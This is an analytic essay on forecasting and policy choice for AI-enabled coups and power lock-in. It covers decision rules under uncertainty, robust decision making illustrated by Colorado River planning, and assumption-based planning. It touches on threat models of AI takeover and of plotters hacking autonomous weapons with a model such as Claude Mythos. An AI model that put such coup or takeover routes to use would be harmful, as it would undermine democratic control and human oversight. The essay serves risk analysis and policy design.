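The estimates of 23, 10 and 46 percent measure different things, so their mean, about 26 percent, is not the probability of any event. The 23 percent figure is conditional on superintelligence, the 10 percent figure is a lower limit on a risk that includes financial losses, and the 46 percent figure is a share of survey respondents. Weighting the sources by quality would not fix this, because averaging reduces error only when people answer the same question.

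None of the sources provides the information needed to convert the numbers to a common event. For example, to compare the MIT result with the Forethought estimate, a forecaster would need to know the chance that a catastrophe from power centralisation leaves fewer than 25 people in control, and the risk for every year after 2030.

Forecasters can check their own estimates for consistency. If fewer than 25 people used AI to gain control of the future and nobody could remove them, they would also meet Stead and Hobbs's definition. Someone who gives that outcome an 8 percent chance must therefore give at least 8 percent to any outcome that meets the definition occurring. They must also give a totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years no higher a probability than one that lasts at least a century.

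## Whether to put numbers on such outcomes when the argument may be wrong

Every published estimate of AI-enabled power concentration depends on an argument that may contain a mistake its author has not noticed. A forecaster can allow for this by adjusting the number, but some critics think governments should not use such numbers at all.

### Adding the chance of a flaw

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. To get the overall chance, a reader also has to consider the case in which it is flawed:

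P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Here X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would then have a one in a thousand chance of happening, the result is

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

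One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

A lower figure in the report would barely reduce the total probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. With that figure and the same assumptions about a flaw, the total would still be one in a million.

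Political estimates are seldom that small, but the arguments behind them are much more likely to be flawed. Treisman's figure implies about a 2 percent chance that American democracy will break down within 30 years. If AI made the yearly risk ten times as high, that chance would be about 19 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance that AI does so, by removing whatever has protected rich democracies, the overall risk is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 19, or a little over 5 percent.

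The same formula lowers very high estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99 percent. Someone who thought his argument had a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and put the risk at 20 percent if it was, would estimate about 92 percent overall, raising the chance of avoiding doom from 1 in 10,000 to about 8 in 100.

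### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into flaws in its theory, its model and its calculation. The theory is the general understanding behind an estimate, the model applies that understanding to the case at hand, and the calculation turns the model into a number. The political examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Error | Past example | Possible example in a political forecast |
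|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating | Wealth protects democracy only while rulers need educated workers |
| Model | The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had neglected the contribution of lithium-7 | The forecaster considers plots by generals and leaves out AI companies |
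| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones | The forecaster enters a yearly risk where the formula needs a 30-year risk |

Even routine calculations go wrong surprisingly often. In studies of hospitals, where a slip can kill a patient, about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involved a dose error. A safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far higher than the estimated risk.

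That study did contain a flaw. It treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe the destruction of their own planet. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower still, below one in a trillion per year. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so a forecaster who finds a flaw still has to estimate the risk some other way.

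Theory is the weakest part of a political forecast. The arithmetic is easy to check, but political scientists disagree about why rich democracies last, and nobody has observed a coup involving an automated army.

Ord and colleagues recommend finding several independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being flawed, there is only a 1 percent chance that both are. But agreement is weak evidence if it has a common source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 AI models' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 10 percent, and nine in ten estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, whereas human AI researchers had given answers from 0 to 100 percent. The models learned from much the same writing, so their answers may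 amount to only a few independent estimates.

Forecasters can also test an argument on smaller, more common disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI systems forecast AI harms of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Within a few years, researchers will be able to judge the forecasts by how well they predicted the smaller harms. A political forecaster could do the same with officials' misuse of AI surveillance, which is far more common than coups.

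### The case against numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past cases, a well-tested theory or personal judgment. For this risk, they find no similar cases and no theory comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely among experts. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 12 percent or more.

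Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record can identify the right forecaster. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, a reviewer using the logarithmic score would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster is better.

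That number is so large because hardly any of the questions concern rare events. A reviewer who asked only about rare events and counted how many happened would need just a few hundred questions. But nobody can find a few hundred events that resemble human extinction or a dictatorship that lasts for centuries.

Their other objection concerns legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason, and a guess is a poor reason even when it is stated as a percentage. People also interpret the same percentage very differently. For example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

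*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 republication of an earlier essay, says the estimates have become no more rigorous since the original. It adds that it isn't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and it favours numerical forecasts on most other subjects.

Their criticism applies to some of the six premises more than others. Researchers can check premise 3 against hundreds of coups and dozens of democratic breakdowns, and premise 4 against some measurements of surveillance. They have almost nothing to check premises 5 and 6 against, so a probability of lock-in is nearly as hard to justify as a probability of extinction.

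In September 2026 a prominent Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and other well-known people gave their own figures. An international relations scholar who writes the newsletter Hegemon replied that such percentages create "an illusion of precision", because there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. The scholar accepts numbers that everyone understands as levels of personal confidence, but also compares keeping AI under control to keeping an army under civilian control, which a country must do for as long as it has an army. On this view, anyone who estimates the chance of "solving" the problem has misunderstood it. A yearly risk that rises if people neglect the safeguards would describe it better.

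Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, both longtime critics of environmental alarmism, object more to the AI debate's focus on extinction than to estimates of its likelihood. They say this focus neglects more plausible catastrophes. They cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people. Forecasters who ask only about lock-in similarly neglect more plausible harms.

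The two writers would rather examine each path to catastrophe and the assumptions behind it. This is good advice, but deciding which paths deserve the most money still requires some idea of which are more likely.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks the wide spread of predictions shows that "we are clueless", but she also thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth than the high ones. The disagreement means that many of the estimates must be wrong, but some may still be better than others.

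Even an accurate number can be useless if it measures the wrong thing. Harford retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not ask whether customers would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government could correctly predict the number of coups but fail to foresee a company gaining control of its ministries without one.

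### Whether every decision implies a probability

The usual reply is that nobody can avoid using probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, officials have to choose using whatever rough probabilities experts can give them. A government that rejects a safeguard is acting as if the risk were too small to justify it.

Suppose a government could spend $100 million on a second supplier of military AI, which would cut the chance of a coup by a tenth. It values the loss of its democracy at $1 trillion. The expense is worthwhile if

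0.1 × *p* × $1 trillion > $100 million,

which means that *p*, the chance of a coup, must be above 0.1 percent. If officials refuse to pay, they seem to believe that the chance is lower.

But an observer can infer very little from the refusal. If the second supplier would cut the risk by only a hundredth, the threshold would be 1 percent. If officials valued democracy at $10 trillion, it would be 0.01 percent. They may also have refused for a reason unrelated to the risk, such as a procurement law. The reply shows that officials must judge, at least implicitly, whether the risk is above or below some threshold, but not that they need a single number or that a published number is good enough to use.

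The reply is effective against anyone who treats the lack of a reliable number as a reason to do nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid that mistake, since they recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Englander, a reader who commented on the essay, asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain, and suggested that policies should also help if the risk is high.

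Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. This standard seems reasonable for a ban on open models, which would affect millions of users. It is less persuasive for many safeguards against an AI-enabled coup, such as a rule that no single official may command all military AI, because they limit the government's power over its citizens.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

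Someone with no good reason to choose 1 percent over 3 percent can give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) uses coin tosses to explain a range of 25 to 50 percent. The event is at least as likely as two heads in a row and no more likely than heads on a single toss. A range of 0.1 to 10 percent runs from about the chance of ten heads in a row to somewhere between the chances of four and three in a row.

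*Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a theory that models a person's beliefs as a committee. Each member has a single precise probability for every event and updates in the usual way when new evidence arrives. The person can draw a conclusion if all the members agree on it.

Even a range as wide as 0.1 to 10 percent supports some conclusions. If a disaster would cost $2 billion and a safeguard would halve its probability, the safeguard is worth between $1 million and $100 million, so every member would buy it at $500,000 and reject it at $200 million. Members may also agree on which of two outcomes is more likely even when the ranges overlap. If the range is 0.1 to 10 percent for a successful coup and 0.01 to 1 percent for lock-in, every member may still think lock-in a tenth as likely as a coup.

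At a price of $20 million, the committee is split. Critics say this makes wide ranges useless, because most real decisions are difficult precisely when the price is neither trivial nor enormous. Troffaes, in a set of slides on these methods, considers the indecision an advantage because it shows people that they have too little data. That helps if they can wait and collect more, but a legislature that must vote next week still needs another rule for choosing.

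New evidence may not narrow the range much either. Suppose an army automates its forces, and all the members consider this five times more likely if a coup is coming than if one is not. The lowest estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent and the highest from 10 to 36 percent, so the range widens in percentage points.

Defenders of ranges point out that many people choose in ways that no single probability can explain. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. They seem to prefer bets with known odds. A range for blue from 0 to two-thirds could explain both choices, but so could a suspicion that the person offering the bet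 is cheating.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a harder objection. Suppose a person's estimate of an event's chance is a range from 10 to 80 percent, and the person is offered two bets. One loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not. The other wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. Each bet has an expected loss at some probabilities in the range, so the person may turn down both, even though taking both guarantees a profit of $5. A legislature that votes separately on two safeguards, each of which works only where the other fails, could make the same mistake by rejecting both.

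In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, so at least one side has a star and at most four do. The evidence for a star is therefore one-sixth, the evidence against is two-sixths, and the remaining half is ignorance.

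The distinction between ignorance and evidence against an outcome can change what a panel's answers mean. Suppose two independent experts answer 15 and 20 percent when asked about a catastrophe. Lohn's method gives a combined belief of 32 percent that it will happen if the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance, but about 4 percent if they represent evidence against it. Lohn admits that different rules for combining evidence can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

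### Pascal's mugging

Very small probabilities cause a different problem. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a dialogue by Bostrom (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true. He therefore expects to gain 100 happy days and lose only one, so he hands over the wallet.

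However low a probability Pascal assigns to the mugger keeping his word, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to outweigh it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), worried that if an AI calculated this way, tiny differences between tiny probabilities would determine everything it did.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, and another is to put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Both have drawbacks. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) shows that such a limit, combined with the view that one should add up everyone's welfare, can favour options that are worse for some people and better for nobody.

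Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that cautious and reckless attitudes to such gambles both lead to trouble. Someone with a ticket certain to win a prize could be offered a series of trades, each of which multiplies the prize by ten but cuts the chance of winning by 1% of its current value. Each trade looks excellent, but after 2,000 of them the chance of winning is about 2 in a billion. Anyone who stops earlier has to turn down a prize ten times as large to avoid a barely noticeable drop in the chance of winning.

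A 1 percent risk of losing a democracy is not a case of "Pascal's mugging." People insure their houses against less likely events, and governments pay to study large asteroid impacts, which have a yearly chance of about one in a billion. The case for a cheap safeguard doesn't depend on astronomical stakes or any view about future generations. Such a risk also wouldn't outweigh every other concern, because there are other risks of similar size. The AI forecasters that Harford describes put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5 percent by 2050. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument about low probabilities and high stakes, which was not its original meaning.

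The line becomes unclear when an argument combines a modest risk with a very small chance of affecting it. Suppose lock-in has a probability of 0.1 percent, a new law would cut that probability by a thousandth of its value, and one campaigner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the law passed. The campaigner's chance of preventing lock-in is 1 in 10 billion. If lock-in would ruin the lives of a trillion future people, the expected benefit is still 100 lives. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses similarly realistic chances to construct a new mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the tiny effect that everyday actions may have on humanity's future.

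An argument is not a Pascal's mugging just because one person has little chance of affecting the outcome. A single vote almost never decides a national election, but millions of votes do, and thousands of campaigners might together have a good chance of passing a law. The argument is more suspect if even their combined effort would hardly change the risk, or if the case for the law depends on counting people who will live more than a hundred years from now. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once extinction is on one side of a calculation, almost any cost on the other side seems tolerable. Including an unspecified number of future generations living under a dictatorship can have the same effect.

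The formula for flawed arguments can also lead to the problem known as Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, the mugger correctly reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible", so Pascal can't give the mugger's promise of a huge reward a probability of zero. By the same reasoning, nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two dangers cancel out. A coup with automated weapons is different because people can describe how it would work and name measures that would make it harder. People can also describe a mechanism for a regime that lasts a million years, but they have no evidence about how often it would work, and it is much less clear how small a probability they should still act on.

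## Choosing policies without an agreed probability

Governments often have to choose a policy while forecasters still disagree about the risk. They can compare policies' expected losses across a range of probabilities, or use decision rules that don't require a probability.

In an invented example, a government is deciding how to respond to the threat of an AI-enabled coup. The threat is real if somebody would seize power unless the government acts. The government could do nothing, adopt moderate safeguards such as buying military AI from several suppliers, or impose severe restrictions by putting all advanced AI under a single state laboratory. The figures in the table are in arbitrary units and include the expected harm from a coup and the burden of the policy.

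| Policy | Cost if the threat is real | Cost if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,000 | 0 |
| Moderate safeguards | 300 | 10 |
| Severe restrictions | 100 | 150 |

Severe restrictions cost more if the threat is not real, because the country then gives up uses of AI that would have been safe.

### Expected cost, worst case and regret

If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, the expected costs are:

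- no action: 1,000*p*
- moderate safeguards: 300*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 290*p*
- severe restrictions: 100*p* + 150(1 − *p*) = 150 − 50*p*

Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss if *p* is below about 1.4 percent, moderate safeguards do if *p* is between about 1.4 and 41 percent, and severe restrictions do if it is higher. Two forecasters who put the risk at 2 and 40 percent should therefore both choose moderate safeguards, even though their estimates differ by a factor of twenty.

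The worst-case rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, does not use *p*. It picks the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed instead choosing the policy whose greatest possible regret is smallest. A policy's regret is its loss minus the loss of the policy that would have been best in hindsight. If the threat is real, severe restrictions are best, with a loss of 100. Moderate safeguards have a loss of 300, so their regret is 200.

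| Policy | Worst cost | Regret if the threat is real | Regret if it is not | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Moderate safeguards | 300 | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| Severe restrictions | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Both rules favour severe restrictions, and because they ignore probabilities, they would do so even if everyone agreed that the chance of a real threat was one in a million. The government would then accept a loss of 150 to avoid an expected loss of 0.001, which is hard to defend when people know at least roughly how large the risk is.

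The worst-case and regret rules can also select different policies. If moderate safeguards lead to a loss of 240 instead of 300 when the threat is real, their greatest regret falls to 140, and the regret rule selects them. The worst-case rule still selects severe restrictions, because their greatest loss is 150, compared with 240 for moderate safeguards.

More strangely, adding an option nobody wants can change which of the other options is best under the regret rule. Suppose an official suggests subsidising the rapid automation of the army, which would bring a benefit of 100 if the threat is not real but cost 1,500 if it is. This option does very badly under the rule. But adding it raises the greatest regret of severe restrictions to 250, because if the threat is not real, the country bears a cost of 150 when it could have had a benefit of 100. The greatest regret of moderate safeguards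 stays at 200, so they are now the best choice.

A government with no agreed reason to favour either possibility could also treat both as equally likely, but the result depends on how it divides up the possibilities. If they are "real" and "not real", the chance of a real threat is 50 percent, and severe restrictions have the lowest expected cost. If "not real" is split into "nobody tries" and "somebody tries and fails", and all three possibilities are treated as equally likely, the chance of a real threat is 33 percent, and moderate safeguards do.

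### Robust decision making, step by step

In most policy analysis, people first agree on assumptions, and analysts then work out the best policy. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts with the policies. Analysts look for the conditions under which each one fails, and people then discuss whether those conditions are plausible enough to worry about.

The participants first frame the choice by specifying their goals, the available policies, what they are uncertain about, and a model that links a policy to its results. In the invented example, they might decide that a policy fails if its expected cost exceeds that of the best alternative by more than 20.

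Analysts then run every policy through many possible futures. If the probability *p* is the only uncertainty, doing nothing fails whenever *p* is above 4.2 percent, severe restrictions fail whenever it is below 35 percent, and moderate safeguards fail only when it is above 47 percent.

The next step is to look for weaknesses in the most promising policy. Moderate safeguards might work less well than expected, for example because a determined president could remove them. If this raised their cost from 300 to 900 when the threat is real, they would fail at any *p* above 17 percent. The policy is therefore vulnerable when the risk is fairly high and one person can undo the safeguards. In a large study, software searches thousands of results for such combinations and describes them as simply as it can.

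Finally, the participants revise the policy and test it again, which still doesn't require the forecasters to agree on *p*. They might require the legislature's consent before anyone removes a safeguard, or prepare stricter measures to use if the estimated risk approaches 17 percent.

### Planning for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. Nobody knows how much water it will carry in 2050, because the region is getting drier at an uncertain rate. The federal Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the largest dams, used robust decision making in a study it completed with the seven river basin states in 2012.

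Analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for water demand and two for how the dams would operate, to make 23,508 futures. One goal was to keep Lake Mead, the largest reservoir in the United States, at least 1,000 feet above sea level. The existing rules tended to fail if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) These conditions were plausible because they had already occurred in the historical record.

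The study then tested four packages of measures, such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation on farms. In each package, the simulated managers introduced the next measure on a list when the levels of the two main reservoirs or the flow over the past five years dropped below a threshold. In futures where the supply declined, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package weighted more toward the environment cost about $5 billion a year but protected the lake less.

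A follow-up analysis in 2015 found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was around 30 percent, probably none of these packages would be enough, and the region would need more drastic changes such as new water markets. The planners still had to discuss probabilities, but robust decision making let them debate whether the chance reached a threshold, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number.

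The current rules for sharing the Colorado River date from 2007 and expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) calls them "not robust enough" and compares five alternatives, including adopting no new rules. Even very large cuts in water use might not stabilise the reservoirs in the driest futures.

This time the analysts used 400 sequences of river flow. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), they kept all 200 sequences from three existing sets, then used an algorithm to add 200 that were as different as possible from the first 200. The sequences' average flows range from about 8 million to 20 million acre-feet a year, compared with a historical average of 14.6 million.

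A policy that works in 60 percent of these futures does not have a 60 percent chance of working, because the analysts chose the futures for variety rather than likelihood. The Bureau of Reclamation calls the method "non-probabilistic" because scientists do not agree on the likelihoods. But choosing the futures still involves judgment. Before the last round of sampling, the analysts removed 996 of 5,600 sequences because they looked too wet to be credible. The analysts probably had good reason, but keeping those sequences would have made every policy seem to fail less often in drought.

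The bureau used robust decision making, held more than 100 meetings and built a website where anyone could design and test a policy, but the states had still not reached a consensus by January 2026, and the bureau did not name a preferred option. On 21 August the federal government imposed its own plan. Arizona, California and Nevada must cut their combined use from 7.5 million to 6.25 million acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028, according to National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026). Nevada sued three days later, arguing in part that the government had not considered a reasonable range of alternatives.

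Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that such methods can repair broken conversations between experts, officials and the public. The Colorado case suggests a limit to this hope. The states had access to the same simulations, but every acre-foot Arizona kept was unavailable to the other states. AI policy has similar conflicts, since a company required to share its best model loses money whatever the simulations show.

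The 2026 plan did adopt one feature of robust decision making. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) describes a ten-year framework that permits a broad range of operations. Within it, the government will write detailed rules for two years at a time, so it can adjust to river conditions instead of relying on one forecast up to 2036.

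### Using the method for AI policy

Recent work on AI policy mostly recommends this approach without yet applying it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public bodies cannot rely on a single forecast of AI progress up to 2030 and should revise their controls as the evidence changes. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making by name. It suggests that governments describe a broad set of possible AI crises, list what they would need to respond, and prioritize capabilities that would help in many futures or offer cheap protection in the worst ones. It warns that officials will otherwise react to whichever risk is getting attention at the time.

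Fully studying AI-enabled coups would be much harder than studying a river. The Colorado model simulates twelve reservoirs month by month, and analysts can check it against a century of records. Nobody has a comparable model of how officers, judges and AI systems would behave during a coup. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* notes that AI scenarios so far have been much more illustrative than comprehensive.

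A simple model can still show which assumptions matter. The example showed that the durability of the safeguards mattered as much as the size of the risk, even though all its numbers were invented. But analysts who leave out a kind of future cannot learn how their policy would perform in it. In a discussion of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an advocate of these methods accepts that the choice of futures can be arbitrary but says there are techniques for choosing them more carefully. People who dislike the result will attack that choice, as in Nevada's lawsuit.

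### Scenario planning and assumption-based planning

Scenario planning is an older, simpler method. Planners write a few detailed stories about the future, without saying how likely each one is, and ask how their organisation would cope. The oil company Shell made it famous in the early 1970s, when its planners described a sudden rise in oil prices before one happened in 1973.

*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) uses four scenarios about who might control AI: American companies keep the lead with little regulation, the US government takes over AI development, Chinese organisations make a surprise breakthrough, or governments and companies around the world form a consortium. Three years later, the first is closest to the truth, but none of the four describes a government that leaves AI companies in private hands and then punishes one for refusing its terms, as happened to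 Anthropic. Four scenarios cannot cover every important combination of events, and their vivid detail can make them seem more likely than they are.

Exercises can test how people would react in a scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants advise the US government during an AI crisis, with someone playing the national security adviser. Each crisis is also meant to be a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) summarise four runs of another crisis in the series, a robot insurgency. Repeating an exercise helps to show whether different groups make the same choices, though four runs are too few to estimate how often they would.

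*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests using forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around a single estimate. Officials would also agree in advance on what would make them abandon a scenario. For example, they should reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress if AI automates more than half of AI research.

Assumption-based planning starts with an existing plan. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed it to help the US Army rethink its plans after the Cold War. Planners list the plan's load-bearing assumptions, which are the ones that would make it fail if they were wrong. They then identify which of these could prove wrong during the plan's lifetime. For each one, they look for shaping actions that make the assumption more likely to hold, hedging actions that limit the damage if it doesn't, and signposts that give early warning.

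A plan to prevent AI-enabled coups might depend on suppliers training military AI to refuse unlawful orders. One load-bearing assumption is that the government will keep buying from suppliers that do this. The appeals court ruling of September 2026, which upheld Anthropic's exclusion from defence work, makes that assumption look vulnerable. A law protecting suppliers that build in such refusals would be a shaping action, and a rule that only human soldiers may guard the legislature would be a hedge. A suitable signpost would be a second supplier removing its limits to win a contract.

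A small office could apply the method in a few days. But it reveals only the assumptions that somebody notices, so planners who all share a belief may never write it down. Outsiders who try to defeat the plan can help expose such beliefs. The method also gives no way to compare the costs of different plans, though a simple cost model like the one in the invented example can help with this.

### When the remedy raises the risk

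The most serious objection to severe precautions is that they may cause the harm they are meant to prevent. In the invented example, the government puts all advanced AI under one state laboratory. This makes premise 2, that a few people control capable AI, true by design.

Suppose severe restrictions add a probability *q* that the officials who run the laboratory take over, and that such a takeover adds a loss of 1,000. If *q* is 5 percent, severe restrictions have the lowest expected loss only when *p* is above 56 percent, compared with 41 percent when *q* is zero. If *q* is 20 percent or more, they never have the lowest expected loss.

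The effect on the other rules is larger. The worst cost of severe restrictions rises from 150 to 1,150, and so does their greatest regret. Both rules now favour moderate safeguards, and would do so even if *q* were one in a billion, because they ignore probabilities. Someone could then reverse the result again by imagining an equally unlikely way for moderate safeguards to end in disaster.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a broader version of this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under the precautionary principle, governments should guard against serious harm even when the evidence is incomplete. But taken literally, the principle would forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. Slow approval of new medicines, for example, protects some patients from side effects while others die waiting for treatment. Sunstein still supports special precautions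 against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as governments consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create.

Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for drastic precautions in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if people could make nuclear weapons with some glass, a piece of metal and an electric current. If only one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 800 such people today. Bostrom argues that a world with such a technology could survive only with extremely effective policing and much stronger global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors for signs of danger.

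Bostrom recognises that a tyrant could abuse these powers, and he does not claim that governments should build such a system now. But the system would largely satisfy premises 4 and 5, since its operators could find any opponent and there might be no independent state to stop them. Officials could also repurpose it, as Moscow's police did with the metro's fare-payment cameras.

Caplan guesses that the chance of lasting world totalitarianism would rise from 0.1 to 25 percent if all countries united under one government. If totalitarianism and the destruction of civilisation are equally bad, a world government would be worth that risk only if it cut the chance of destruction by about 25 percentage points. Someone who expects a black ball soon might accept that trade-off. The arguments for and against surveillance therefore both depend on a probability.

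Fear of AI could lead to centralisation without anyone planning a dictatorship. In Pavel and colleagues' takeover scenario, concern about catastrophe leads the US government to seize control of AI development, and the United States and a few partners monopolise computing power, algorithms and talent. Other governments may then start their own programmes for fear of being left behind. Hadshar's fictional story of a secret council that ends up dependent on two companies begins similarly.

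Some precautions are harder for a future government to abuse. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes biological attacks harder without monitoring private conversations. Requiring two independent officials to approve any change to a military AI system's instructions divides control over the system. Officials assessing a safeguard should ask what the worst plausible future government could do with it.

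### Signposts and Bayesian updating

A government that starts with moderate safeguards needs to know when to change its policy. It can use signposts, which are observations, named in advance, that would change an estimate or trigger a new policy.

Bayes' rule determines how far an estimate should move. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

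new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely an observation is if the claim is true as if it is false. An estimate of 2 percent means odds of 2 to 98. If an observation is five times as likely when the threat is real as when it is not, the odds become 10 to 98, and the estimate rises to 10/108, or about 9 percent.

In the invented example, moderate safeguards are the best choice at both 2 and 9 percent, so this observation would not change the policy. Severe restrictions have the lowest expected loss only once the estimate reaches 41 percent. To get there from 2 percent, the government would need evidence about 34 times as likely if the threat is real as if it is not. Two independent observations with ratios of five would raise the estimate to 34 percent, still too low. If they had the same cause, such as a single leap in AI capability, the second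 would raise the estimate by less.

Evidence can also lower the estimate. If a likely warning sign fails to appear, and its absence is five times as likely without a threat as with one, an estimate of 2 percent falls to 0.4 percent. Doing nothing would then have the lowest expected cost. If people name signposts only for danger, their estimates can never fall.

### Whether Claude Mythos should raise estimates of coup risk

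In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Some people argued that this should raise estimates of the risk of an AI-enabled coup.

Their main reason is that such a model lets fewer people disrupt a country. Davidson and colleagues had described a route to power in which plotters hack an army's autonomous weapons, disabling some and taking control of others. A small group with a model like Mythos would need fewer skilled hackers. Since plotters mainly need to keep other forces from intervening, a short disruption at the right moment might be enough.

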